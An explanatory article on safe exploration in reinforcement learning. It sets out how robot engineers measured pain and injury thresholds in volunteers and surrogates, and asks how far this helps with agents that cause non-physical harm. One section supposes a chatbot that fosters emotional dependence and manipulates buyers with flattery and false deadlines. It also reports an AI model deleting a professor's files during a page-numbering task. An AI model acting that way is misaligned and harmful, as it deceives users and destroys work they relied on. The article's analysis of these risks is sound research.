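# Learning where harm begins without causing it: what robot safety offers to agents whose harms are not physical

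## Why can an agent not find out what harms people by trying?

Safe exploration is a field of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn by acting when some of the actions open to it would do serious harm. An agent is any program that chooses actions, such as the software that steers a robot arm or a language model that answers people's messages and runs commands on their computers. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earned more of it. The agent can learn a task this way without having it explained, as long as someone scores the results.

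Engineers who build robots to work beside people have faced the physical version of this problem and found a workable answer. It is less clear how much of that answer would help with agents that can hurt people without touching them.

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) trained a six-jointed robot arm to reach random target positions next to a person busy at the same table. The arm scored −1 for every step before it reached the target and 0 once it had, so faster motions scored better. At first such an agent cannot predict the results of its actions, so it has to explore, which means trying actions to learn what they do. Thumm and Althoff began training with purely random movements. An agent that skipped this stage and settled on the first motion that worked might never find a faster one.

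The person at that table was an animation made from motion-capture recordings. When the arm and the person collided, the episode ended, the arm went back to its starting position and the animation began again, but a collision with a living worker can't be undone this way.

Designers therefore add constraints. A constraint is a condition that the agent's actions must satisfy whatever reward they would bring. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) gives the problem a compact form. Write $x_t$ for the situation at time $t$, $u_t$ for the action, and $f$ for the way the world responds, so that $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. The agent looks for a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation, which solves

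$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(x_t,u_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_t) \le 0 \ \text{ at every } t.$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For the arm, $h$ could be the force on the worker's hand minus the largest force that does no harm. The paper also requires the constraint to hold during learning, for every intermediate policy as well as the final one. This requirement separates safe exploration from the rest of safe reinforcement learning, and a robot that hurts people for a month before it learns to treat them gently does not meet it.

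In that formulation the unknown is $f$. The handover arm has a second unknown, $h$, which is how much force hurts a person. The arm can learn $f$, the force its movements produce, by hitting a metal plate with a sensor in it, but it cannot learn $h$ that way because $h$ depends on people.

### The dilemma

Suppose the arm has brushed the worker's hand two hundred times, never with more than 60 newtons (about the weight of a six-kilogram bag), and the worker never minded. The agent now knows that the boundary lies somewhere above 60 newtons. It can always stay below 60, which is safe but perhaps needlessly slow, or it can press harder. But it can find the boundary by trial only by hurting the worker, which is what knowing the boundary should prevent.

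Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe the simplest form of this as the "Heaven or Hell problem". An agent has two actions, one that brings unlimited reward and one that brings unlimited loss. Nothing indicates which is which, so the agent can do no better than guess. In Liaw and Plaut's model, an agent may always decline to act, for a reward of zero, but it then learns nothing about what acting would have brought. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions directly.

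Reinforcement learning can work by trial and error because most of its theory assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake. The theory may assume that no single loss exceeds a fixed bound, that the environment restarts after each episode, as the animated worker did, or that the agent can get from any situation back to any other. Under such assumptions, trying everything is sensible because later gains make up for early mistakes.

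The standard theory adds up payoffs and requires the average shortfall per step to shrink towards zero, which can hide a large risk of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues instead treat each payoff as the chance of getting through that step without catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm, and multiply the payoffs. If every handover has a 99.9% chance of going well, the average looks excellent, but the chance that a thousand handovers in a row all go well is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

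An agent could instead be trained in a laboratory or a simulator, where the assumptions do hold. This helps a good deal, but Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in the world that its training did not contain, and learned systems often behave unpredictably in such situations. A more basic difficulty for the arm is that a simulator can calculate that the gripper struck the virtual hand with 150 newtons, but it cannot determine whether this hurt unless somebody has already specified how much force hurts.

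A stronger objection is that an agent could approach the boundary gradually, raising the force one newton at a time. That can work if the first harm past the boundary is mild and somebody notices it. Both conditions hold for a slow press on the back of a hand, but not for every harm, and much of what follows depends on where they fail.

### Why a penalty comes too late

The obvious fix is to penalize harm in the reward, for example by subtracting a thousand points for every bruise. Liaw and Plaut count this as one of the two main ways of modelling safe exploration, the other being a separate constraint, and point out that both face the same obstacle.

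A learning rule changes the agent's behaviour in response to rewards the agent has received. Until the first bruise, the agent has never received the penalty for bruising someone, so it rates a hard, fast handover as it would if there were no penalty. The first bruise lowers that rating somewhat. Since most fast handovers bruise nobody, the agent needs many more of them, and several more bruises, before it can estimate the risk well.

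Even then, the agent may go on harming people. Suppose a fast handover saves two steps, worth two points, and bruises the worker once in a thousand times. If the penalty is 1,000 points per bruise, it averages one point per handover, so a fully informed agent will choose speed and bruise somebody about once every thousand parts. With a penalty of a million points, a well-informed agent will slow down, but it still has to bruise people to become well informed. The size of the penalty determines how much harm counts in the agent's choices, but the agent cannot learn from it where harm begins.

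Thumm and Althoff reject penalties because adjusting the reward cannot settle the trade-off between safety and speed in every case. They also look at methods that train the agent under constraints. These methods reduce the number of dangerous interactions, some of them to very few, but none can guarantee zero. Thumm and Althoff consider even a very small chance of collision unacceptable when a person is next to the arm.

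### Working beside people

Keeping people away from the machine is a constraint that has always been available and requires no knowledge of pain. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, a year in which factories installed more than 600,000. The technical manual of OSHA, the US agency for workplace safety, lists traditional protections, including fences, gates that stop the robot when they open, and light curtains that stop it when someone breaks the beam. But this separation leaves much work manual. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization, notes that companies often cannot automate operations that need human intervention if nobody may come near the running robot.

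The industry's response is collaborative robots, arms meant to share a workspace with people. ISO (2025), the current standard for robot applications, has dropped this slightly misleading name on the grounds that only a whole application can count as collaborative. For example, an arm that is harmless when gripping a box of paper tissues may be dangerous when gripping a hot metal bolt. The standard covers several ways of working near people, two of which matter here.

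In speed and separation monitoring, sensors monitor the space around the robot arm, and the arm slows or stops before a person can reach it. Once stopped, it stays still until the person has left. The engineer has to know where people are, how fast they can move and how long the arm takes to brake, but does not have to know anything about pain. Thumm and Althoff, who built their own protection on this principle, assume that no part of a person moves faster than two metres per second. The worker can still take the part from the stopped arm, but every approach delays the work.

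In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but only below set force, pressure or energy limits. OSHA's manual, which follows the 2012 and 2016 rules, describes two ways to achieve this. A manufacturer can build an arm too light and slow to do damage, or can put sensors in the joints and have safety-rated controls slow or stop the arm when the readings rise. The limits depend on the part of the body and on whether the robot clamps it against something or it can move freely away. Contact with the face, temples or throat is not allowed. In many workplaces, the arm runs fast when nobody is near and slows to a speed at which contact is tolerable when somebody walks up.

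Power and force limiting brings the dilemma back because it is the way of working that allows contact, and somebody then has to know how much contact a person can take.

### Harm, marker, threshold, limit

People who discuss that question easily confuse four things. *Harm* is the damage itself, such as a broken finger or a torn tendon. A *harm marker* is a mild, observable sign that appears before serious harm. For robot contact, the usual marker is the first feeling of pain, because a hand under slowly rising pressure normally starts to hurt before it is injured. A *threshold* is the measured level at which the marker appears in one person. A *limit* is the level the machine may not exceed, which somebody chooses based on the thresholds of many people.

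In an invented example, three workers first feel pain at 130, 180 and 240 newtons. No further measurement will turn these thresholds into a limit. Somebody has to decide whether to protect the most sensitive worker and how much margin to leave for someone more sensitive still. A robot may exceed the resulting limit without hurting anyone, or stay within it and hurt someone whom the sample did not represent. A worker with nerve damage in the hand may also be injured without any warning pain. Limits can be revised too. The 2016 specification came with a note that its force and power values would probably change in later editions, and the 2025 standard keeps its contact limits in an annex marked "informative", which in ISO's usage means guidance.

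Experimenters can find the boundary because it has a marker, the first feeling of pain. Plaut and colleagues assume that an agent observes only whether a catastrophe happened, not how close it came to one, though they allow in a footnote that an agent may sometimes be able to detect "close calls". The first feeling of pain is a close call that an experimenter can produce on purpose, in small doses, with somebody who has agreed to it and can end it at any moment.

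So in robotics, people find out what causes harm before the agent starts learning. Researchers measure the onset of pain in volunteers, and a committee turns the measurements into limits. Only then does a robot learn by trial and error, with a safety shield to keep it within those limits. The shield is software that checks each intended action and replaces any that it cannot verify as safe. In Liaw and Plaut's classification, this amounts to full prior knowledge of the constraint, the simplest assumption that removes the Heaven or Hell problem. They add that such knowledge may not be available in practice. Other researchers have proved what an agent can achieve with less knowledge, for instance when it can ask a mentor or knows one safe action.

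### Harm without contact

Non-physical harm is psychological, social or financial harm that involves no force on the body. An agent that learns from reward can cause such harm while it explores, just as the robot arm can cause physical harm. The search for a marker differs from case to case.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is one example. Suppose a company rewards its chatbot for conversations that users come back to. A lonely user begins to talk to it every evening and, over some months, stops calling friends. No single reply does the damage, so no moment corresponds to the gripper meeting the hand. The reward also rises the whole time, so the agent learns to do more of the same.

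Manipulation raises a different difficulty because the people harmed may never notice it. An agent that earns reward when people agree to a purchase may learn to flatter them or to claim falsely that the offer ends tonight. People in pain know it at once and can say so, but an experimenter who relies on people's own reports would record no harm from manipulation they hadn't noticed.

The third case is an agent that deletes someone's files. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that William Baude of the University of Chicago gave Anthropic's model Claude a page-numbering job and lost his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. He later recovered the files through the storage service Dropbox. This harm is easy to observe, unlike dependence or manipulation, but it happened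 all at once, with no mild first stage comparable to the first feeling of pain. The loss stayed small only because a copy existed elsewhere.

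## How was the onset of pain from robot contact measured?

In studies published between 2014 and 2024, research groups in Germany and South Korea measured the load at which contact like that from a robot arm first causes pain. They pressed or struck volunteers with specially built machines instead of robots, because an experimenter can set the load precisely and raise it a little at a time. Pressing imitates clamped contact, and striking imitates free contact, in which the body part can move away.

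### Slow pressing

Occupational physicians at the University of Mainz searched the literature in 2010 and found no systematic, standardized measurements of how much pressure causes pain at different points of the body. In *Kollaborierende Roboter*, Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) set out to measure this at 29 points, which they chose with robotics experts from the German standards body. They excluded the eyes and larynx because of the medical risk, and the feet because factory workers wear safety shoes.

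The 100 volunteers were healthy and aged 18 to 66, and 40 of them worked in metalworking firms. Each sat or stood in supports that held the body still while an algometer, a machine for measuring sensitivity to pain, pushed a rounded square plunger 14 millimetres wide against the skin. The force rose by 5 newtons per second at most points, and by 2 newtons per second at the temple, the chewing muscle and the neck. The volunteer pressed a button as soon as the pressure became barely noticeable pain, and the plunger drew back. The team repeated this three times at every point, usually over two days.

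Raising the force slowly keeps the reading close to the true pain threshold. If a person takes 0.3 seconds to press the button, the force rises by another 1.5 newtons. At 100 newtons per second, the same delay would add 30 newtons, twice the typical threshold of the chewing muscle.

That typical value comes from *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, a summary by DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance, which paid for the study. Half the volunteers felt pain in the chewing muscle by 15 newtons, and the middle 80% of volunteers first felt it between 9 and 26 newtons. On the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, and the middle 80% ranged from 35 to 102.

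In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) at Kyung Hee University in South Korea tested 90 men aged 20 to 50 at 15 points on the body. They used a machine with a plunger that moved forward at one millimetre per second, and only after both the volunteer and the operator had switched off a safety lock. They tried it on a dummy first. They reported pressure, the force on each square centimetre of skin, because a narrow edge hurts sooner than a broad surface. The average threshold was lowest over a nerve in the arm, at 65 newtons per square centimetre, and highest on the back of the hand, at 196. On the neck muscle, individual thresholds ranged from 24 to 447.

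In a later study from the same university, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022), Han, Park and colleagues pressed on 40 men in their twenties at all 29 points, recorded the onset of pain, and kept pressing until the men could bear no more. On the back of the non-dominant hand, three quarters of the men had felt pain by 96 newtons, and three quarters had reached their maximum by 460 newtons. Han and colleagues expected that a standard based on first pain would make robots slow, so they wanted to know whether robots could work to a less cautious one.

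### The Magdeburg procedure

The largest of these studies ran from 2015 to 2019 in Magdeburg, where engineers from Fraunhofer IFF, an applied research institute, worked with physicians from the city's university. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) reports about 29,000 individual results from pressing on and striking 112 people at 28 points on the body. At most points, the team pressed a blunt surface against about 40 people and struck about 40 others. For the head, 20 people took both tests.

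The team advertised in local newspapers and held a meeting for everyone who replied, where a scientist and a physician explained the tests. People then had a week to sign up. The team drew participants at random from the suitable men and women, and physicians examined them for conditions that could put them at risk or distort the results. Each participant signed a consent form and was free to refuse without giving a reason. An ethics committee had approved the plan, and insurance covered the volunteers against injury.

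Before the first test, the physicians assessed the risk at every point of the body and set the order of testing. Arms, hands and legs came early because they withstand outside forces well. These tests confirmed that the forces that caused pain were well below those that could do serious damage. The team waited for these results before testing the head and applying blows to the chest and abdomen.

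The physicians ruled out testing the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it, and a volunteer might have briefly lost consciousness and fallen. The Mainz team had judged the risk differently and pressed on the neck, though at the reduced rate. Behrens and Pliske used the Mainz measurements to estimate the missing value.

In a pressing test, the supervisor secured the body part with straps and vacuum cushions and marked the exact spot. The volunteer put on a sleep mask and headphones playing nature sounds, and held a switch with three positions. When the volunteer moved the switch to the middle position, the supervisor turned a crank that pushed a rod forward at one millimetre per second. The crank drove the rod only while the switch stayed in that position. At the first slight pain, the volunteer pushed the switch to its last position and the rod sprang back.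 The team waited at least 45 seconds before repeating the test.

For blows, the team used a pendulum on bars 80 centimetres long. The supervisor hooked it at a low starting height, released it, caught it as it bounced off the volunteer, and hooked it one step higher. The next blow came about five seconds later. Each blow was 0.05 metres per second faster than the last, or 0.01 metres per second faster on the head, up to a maximum of 1.25 metres per second. The volunteer said "stop" when a blow had caused slight pain.

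The equal steps in speed rest on a simple model. Treat the tissue as a spring of stiffness $c$. A pendulum of mass $m$ and speed $v$ comes to rest when the spring has absorbed all its energy of motion, at a compression $x$ for which

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}cx^2, \qquad \text{so the peak force is} \qquad F = cx = v\sqrt{cm}.$$

Force therefore grows in proportion to speed, so equal steps in speed give roughly equal steps in force. This is only an approximation, because real tissue stiffens under compression and absorbs some of the energy.

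The team used a pendulum of about 16.2 kilograms in the first session and one of 5.8 kilograms in another session at least three days later. According to the model, the lighter pendulum should produce $\sqrt{5.8/16.2}$, or about 60%, of the force at the same speed. The team could therefore save time by starting the second session at the speed that had hurt in the first, without exceeding the force the volunteer had already felt.

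### A threshold between two blows

Pressing measures the pain threshold directly, because the threshold is the force at the moment the volunteer moves the switch, apart from a small delay. A blow peaks within a few hundredths of a second, too fast for anyone to stop it partway or increase it until it hurts. The volunteer can only judge it afterwards, so the experimenter learns that the threshold lies somewhere between a blow that did not hurt and the next one, which did.

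Statisticians call such data interval-censored. Write $L$ for the force of the last painless blow and $R$ for the force of the first painful one. Behrens and Pliske estimated the threshold $z$ by the midpoint, with special rules for the two ends of the scale:

$$z = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}(L+R) & \text{in the usual case,} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}R & \text{if the very first blow hurts,} \\ L & \text{if even the hardest blow does not hurt.} \end{cases}$$

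Suppose a blow to the back of the hand at 0.60 metres per second produces 180 newtons and does not hurt, and the next one, at 0.65, produces 195 newtons and does. The estimated pain threshold is $(180+195)/2 = 187.5$ newtons. This estimate is off by at most 7.5 newtons if the volunteer judged both blows correctly and the threshold did not shift between them. Earlier research had not settled whether a quick series of blows changes a person's sensitivity.

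The estimates are less precise in the special cases. If the first blow produces 60 newtons and hurts, the rule sets the threshold at 30 newtons, although the true threshold could be 5 or 55. If someone feels no pain even at full speed, the rule uses the force of the hardest blow as their threshold. That is certainly too low, but for a safety limit it is better to underestimate the threshold than to overestimate it.

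Smaller steps in speed narrow the interval and so make the threshold more precise. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) struck 37 men on the upper arm and thigh with a pendulum, starting at 0.8 metres per second, and applied the same midpoint rule. They give the step as 0.1 metres per second in their methods but as 0.5 in their results. Under the spring model, a first step of 0.1 raises the force by 12.5%, while a step of 0.5 raises it by more than 60%, so the precision of their thresholds depends heavily on which figure is right.

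The Magdeburg team strapped the body part down so that the pendulum would hit the right spot, but in a real collision an arm or leg can give way. Han and colleagues left the body part free, and the men in their study mostly reported pain at higher forces than the Magdeburg volunteers had. Thresholds also varied with the shape of the striking surface. On the upper arm, the median was 220 newtons with a broad cylinder and 137 with a wedge.

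### How much people differ

The table gives some of Behrens and Pliske's results with a soft, blunt surface three centimetres across. Each entry is the median in newtons, with the lowest and highest single results in brackets.

| Point on the body | Slow pressing | Blow |
|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 22 (4–86) | 48 (19–141) |
| Forehead | 76 (3–294) | 85 (10–486) |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 107 (21–263) | 188 (46–584) |
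| Thigh | 106 (33–306) | 155 (38–534) |

At every point the team tested, people withstood more force from a blow than from slow pressing. Results at a single point varied even more. One press on the back of the hand began to hurt at 21 newtons and another at 263. The team tested everyone several times, so some of this variation is within one person, but Muttray and colleagues found that most of the variation in their own data came from differences between people.

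Nobody has found a characteristic that predicts how sensitive a particular worker is to pain. Men had higher thresholds than women in Mainz, but in Magdeburg they did so only at some points of the body. Muttray and colleagues also found higher thresholds among metalworkers, but Behrens and Pliske found no significant difference between industrial workers and other people. Age hardly mattered in Mainz, but among the Korean men in the 2019 study, those under 30 were more sensitive than the older men at all 15 points. The measurements therefore yield a wide distribution of thresholds for each point.

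### What happened to the volunteers

After each test in Magdeburg, the supervisor checked the volunteer's skin for swelling or bleeding and asked how the volunteer felt before going on. Nobody suffered even a slight injury, and the insurer paid no claims.

Park and colleagues had a dermatologist examine 4,050 photographs of the skin they had pressed. Dents and redness were common, four photographs showed scratches, and nobody reported a mark that lasted until the next day. In the 2022 study, which continued up to the worst pain the men could bear, very few of them had minor bruises. Some were still sore over the breastbone and at the base of the neck one or two days later, but only when somebody pressed there. None needed hospital treatment.

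In the Mainz study, however, Muttray and colleagues counted 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, about one in 750. They occurred in ten people, at the pelvis, thigh and calf. One woman developed two bruises on the first day, and the physicians took her out of the study. These volunteers had stopped the machine when they first felt what they took to be pain, so pain does not always come before a minor injury. None of the bruises appeared in the first round of tests, which suggests that repeated pressing on the same spot contributed.

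Sixteen small bruises are still little harm for measuring the onset of pain across the whole body. In early findings from other volunteers, bruising began at roughly three times the force at which pain began.

### Relying on people's own reports

An instrument can record the force on a person's hand, but only the person can report that it hurts, so the measured pain threshold depends on what the experimenter has taught people to report.

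In Mainz, the volunteers had to react to barely noticeable pain. Park and colleagues set the threshold at 4 to 5 on a scale where 10 is unbearable. They described this to the men as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door, which is surely more than barely noticeable. In 2022 the Korean researchers taught a milder definition, a pain after which one would go on using the robot. In the 2019 study, a quarter of the men did not report pain on the forehead until the pressure passed 124 newtons per square centimetre. In 2022 that figure was 61. The second group was younger and was tested with a different machine, so the new definition may not explain the whole drop, but it would lower the figures.

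Volunteers also had to tell pain from discomfort. The Mainz team gave each volunteer ten practice runs, and the Magdeburg team gave several in the first session, but the Magdeburg researchers still could not establish whether people had stopped too early or too late. Stopping too early lowers the eventual limit and makes the robot slower, while stopping too late raises the limit and may expose a more sensitive worker to pain.

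Fear could make people stop early, so Muttray and colleagues gave their 100 volunteers an anxiety questionnaire. Only one scored as unusually anxious before the first measurement. But on a personality test, 77 scored below average for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and become upset. People who volunteer to be hurt in a laboratory may not react like workers whose workplace happens to have a robot.

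Expectation is more difficult to rule out in the pendulum tests because each blow was stronger than the last. A volunteer who notices this may say "stop" when they expect pain rather than when they feel it. An occasional weaker blow would add no danger and would reveal this, because a volunteer who is reporting actual pain should not say "stop" after it.

A tensed muscle can also change the result, and people tense up when they see something coming. Participants in Magdeburg wore a sleep mask and headphones to prevent this. In the 2024 study, men whose limbs were free could flinch away from the pendulum, which Han and colleagues name as a possible source of error.

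Even without any of these influences, one person's threshold varies from one time to another, according to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, a description of the Mainz apparatus. The Mainz team asked volunteers every hour how sleepy they were and arranged breaks for the tired ones. Park and colleagues compared three repeated measurements at each point and found fair or good agreement at most points. Agreement was poor on the back of the hand, which a robot could easily hit while handing over parts.

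Chance errors of this kind are a lesser concern because they are small compared with the differences between people and partly cancel out over many tests. A definition of pain that is too generous shifts everyone's threshold in the same direction, so testing more volunteers will not reveal the error.

### Rules for a volunteer threshold study

These experiments found the boundary of harm by crossing it slightly, over and over. Several features of the design made that acceptable.

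The experimenters always started with contact too weak to hurt and increased it in steps small enough that the first step past the pain threshold caused only slight pain. Steps need to be smaller where harm grows faster past the threshold or could become more severe, which is why the Magdeburg team cut them to a fifth of their usual size on the head.

The marker must be mild and temporary, and it must come before serious harm. The Magdeburg physicians had the team check this last condition, starting with arms and legs, where a mistake would have done the least damage. They left out the neck because contact there might have made a volunteer faint before any useful warning, whatever the step size.

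The volunteer must be able to end the test, because they are the first to know when it hurts. The Magdeburg switch gave more protection than an emergency button, since the rod moved forward only while the volunteer actively allowed it. A pendulum offers less protection, because saying "stop" after a blow only prevents the next one. The experimenter must therefore be confident before each release that the volunteer can tolerate the full impact.

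Finally, people must know what they are agreeing to and be free to leave, and physicians must turn away those for whom the tests would be dangerous. Muttray and colleagues excluded pregnant women and people with nerve disorders, brittle bones or poor blood clotting, and they warn that their thresholds do not readily apply to people who are ill. The data are therefore missing some of the workers a robot could injure most easily.

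## How is injury studied without injuring anyone?

The volunteers in Germany and South Korea stopped at the first pain or, at most, at the worst pain they could bear, so their results don't show how hard a robot must hit a person to cause a bruise, cut or fracture. Designers need to know this because a robot may malfunction and exceed a pain limit, and because thresholds measured with blunt plungers don't apply to a tool like a screwdriver. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* permits loads up to either the pain threshold or the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a minor bruise, depending on the risk at the workplace.

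Researchers can't keep raising the load on volunteers until someone is injured, so they mostly hit surrogates. A surrogate is anything tested in place of a living person, such as a dummy, a dead body or a piece of animal tissue.

### Crash-test dummies

The car industry already had surrogates and ways of scoring them. Its Head Injury Criterion, for example, converts the acceleration of a dummy's head into a number that corresponds to a probability of injury. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes tests at an automobile club's crash-test centre, where a 14-kilogram arm from the German Aerospace Center struck a standard dummy at up to 2 metres per second. Every score for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the range that car testers colour green. The researchers also hit a simplified dummy head with industrial robots weighing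 up to 2,350 kilograms. At speeds up to 2 metres per second, the estimated probability of a serious head injury was at most about 0.15%.

This is less surprising once one works out the force. Take the spring model of the pendulum again, but let the head have a mass $m_H$ and be free to move. Let $m_R$ be the robot's effective mass, the mass with which it acts at the point and in the direction of the collision. The peak force is then

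$$F = v\sqrt{c\,\frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}}.$$

For a very heavy robot, the fraction approaches $m_H$, so adding more mass barely increases the force. An effective mass of about 17 kilograms produces 90% of the greatest possible force. Haddadin and colleagues compare being hit by an extremely heavy robot to running into a wall at the same speed. At 2 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, such a collision does not cause serious injury.

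But the same researchers calculated that, under worst-case assumptions, a heavy robot moving at between 0.5 and 1 metre per second could break most bones of the face. A robot can therefore receive a green score at a speed that could break a person's jaw. Engineers designed the Head Injury Criterion to identify life-threatening accidents, and robots that work beside people rarely move fast enough for it to be informative. A dummy's sensors record acceleration, force and deflection, which don't show whether a person would have been bruised or cut.

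### Drop tests on pig tissue

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center therefore turned to real tissue. *On Making Robots Understand Safety* (Haddadin, Haddadin and colleagues, 2012) set out to relate a robot's mass, speed and shape directly to medically graded injuries, so that the robot's controller could take those injuries into account. A German article from the same group, *Biomechanisch sichere Geschwindigkeitsregelung für die Mensch-Roboter Interaktion* (Haddadin, Haddadin and colleagues, 2013), reports the results of dropping a weight 276 times onto fresh pieces of pig belly wall. The tip of the weight was either a 45-degree wedge or a sphere with a radius of 5 or 12.5 millimetres.

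The researchers graded the damage on the AO classification, an international scale surgeons use for fractures. It suited them because medicine usually treats minor injuries as side effects of fractures, and the scale grades skin, muscles and tendons, and nerves and blood vessels separately. They examined the skin straight after each drop and later removed the sample to examine it more closely. If the skin had not opened, they checked small preserved cubes of tissue under a microscope for damage the eye would miss.

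They took a bruise without broken skin as the worst injury a robot should be allowed to cause, because it heals completely. According to Fraunhofer IFF's *Robots*, accident insurers, robot makers and users similarly agree that a collision may cause slight swelling or a bruise, but not even a slight abrasion.

For each shape, the researchers fitted a straight line to the masses and speeds that produced this worst allowed injury:

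$$v_{\max} = c_1 m + c_2, \qquad c_1 < 0.$$

The researchers then lowered the line until every damaging drop lay above it. A robot with a larger effective mass has to move more slowly, by an amount that depends on the shape.

If energy alone decided the outcome, the permitted speed would fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the mass. The researchers instead fitted a straight line to their data, because a physical model of injury would need its own validation and might be less accurate. The line is of little use outside the range of masses they tested. They overrode it at both ends, allowing no more than 4.5 metres per second for light masses and no less than 0.1 for heavy ones. The minimum is not based on injury data; it stops the arm from stalling in positions where its effective mass becomes very large.

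### Fingers and sharp edges

A robot that hands over parts is more likely to hit a hand than a belly. A group at the Technical University of Munich, including two of the drop-test researchers, later tested pig feet, using the dew claw, a small toe at the back of the foot, in place of a human finger. They struck it with a wedge, a pointed corner and the edge of a metal sheet about 1.5 millimetres thick.

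Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, imitated a clamped finger by dropping weights of 0.5 to 8 kilograms onto pig claws that could not move away. After 351 drops, they concluded that a robot could avoid causing open wounds at up to 0.5 metres per second, and in some cases at up to 1, provided its effective mass was low enough. They then had a robot push a screwdriver and the edge of a circuit board against claws fixed to a wall, at 0.1 and 0.2 metres per second. None of the 29 hits opened the skin, though 21 left an imprint. This supports using the database to choose a robot's speed, but it does not show that a human finger would have fared equally well, because both tests used pig claws.

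In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied free contact by tying the claw or foot to one pendulum and swinging another into it 720 times. The first pendulum had an effective mass of 2.6 or 6.4 kilograms, to imitate a forearm or a whole arm that can swing back. The second represented a light robot of 3 to 9 kilograms. Of the 714 valid collisions, 333 cut the skin and another 19 went through it and damaged tendon or bone. The table shows the share of collisions that cut the skin with the heavier arm at different robot speed limits.

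| Shape | Up to 2 m/s | Up to 1 m/s | Up to 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 31.8% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Corner | 62.7% | 31.7% | 16.7% |
| Sheet | 39.6% | 6.3% | 0% |

With the lighter arm, none of the shapes cut the skin at up to 0.5 metres per second.

The robot masses and speeds that injured a free claw were more than double those that injured a clamped one. Kinetic energy doubles when mass doubles and quadruples when speed doubles, so a free hand should tolerate at least twice the energy that a clamped one does, and possibly much more. Kirschner and colleagues do not calculate this energy ratio themselves.

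The spring model gives a similar answer. A clamped finger has to absorb all the robot's energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}m_R v^2$. In free contact, the robot and the hand keep part of that energy as motion, and the tissue absorbs at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2.$$

If tissue can absorb the same amount of energy whether or not the hand is free to move, a free hand can tolerate a robot with $1 + m_R/m_H$ times as much energy as a hand that is held in place. For an effective robot mass of 5 kilograms, this factor is 2.9 with the lighter arm and 1.8 with the heavier one.

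Few accidental blows land squarely, so Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, staged 1,080 collisions in which the shape struck a free pig foot at an angle and slid along it, which they call shearing contact. The collisions cut or scraped the skin or damaged a tendon in 11% of cases at 45 degrees and 19% at 70 degrees. A sliding blow could carry more than twice as much energy as the square blows of 2024 before it opened the skin. A designer who does not know how a robot will hit somebody should therefore plan for a square blow.

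Kirschner and colleagues used the lowest energies that had caused injury to derive limits for sliding contact of 0.78 joules for the corner, 1.10 for the sheet and 2.68 for the wedge. An arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms reaches 0.78 joules at about 0.7 metres per second.

The limit for the corner is the least certain. The lightest pendulum at the lowest speed, 1 metre per second, carried roughly 0.7 joules, so the limit of 0.78 joules is close to the gentlest blow tested. The corner still occasionally cut the skin at the gentlest settings, so injury could begin well below that limit. The researchers ask for tests at lower energies.

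### How far beyond pain does a bruise begin?

Standards committees chose pain limits because they assumed that pain comes before injury. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, a paper by researchers in Magdeburg, also argues that it does.

Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2023), in *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries*, pointed out that nobody had verified the assumption. They tested it by striking 22 volunteers with a pendulum at four places on the hand and arm, raising the intensity over several weeks until a bruise or swelling appeared. They then calculated the load at which a quarter of people would have such an injury and compared it with the existing pain limits. The pain limits gave suitable protection, but not at every place. Even where a limit was suitable by this measure, some of the most sensitive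 quarter of people may bruise at loads below it.

The estimate that injury takes roughly three times as much force as pain has a narrow basis. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) take it from a 2021 conference paper by two Magdeburg engineers and add that nobody has fully explained how the onset of pain relates to the onset of injury.

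Their own experiment gives a reason to doubt that one ratio fits every contact. They pressed plungers of three sizes against the arms of 11 men. Just above the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 newtons with a plunger 7 millimetres wide, 64 newtons with one 14 millimetres wide, and 32 newtons with one 24 millimetres wide. The ratio must therefore change with the size of the object, unless the force needed to bruise rises and falls in the same odd pattern.

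The earlier pressing studies don't fit a fixed factor either. The Mainz volunteers who bruised at first pain had a ratio of one or less. Very few of the Korean men bruised, even though they bore several times the force of first pain on the back of the hand. A factor of three may fairly describe the typical gap, but a designer can't count on it as a safety margin for a particular worker.

### What makes a surrogate valid?

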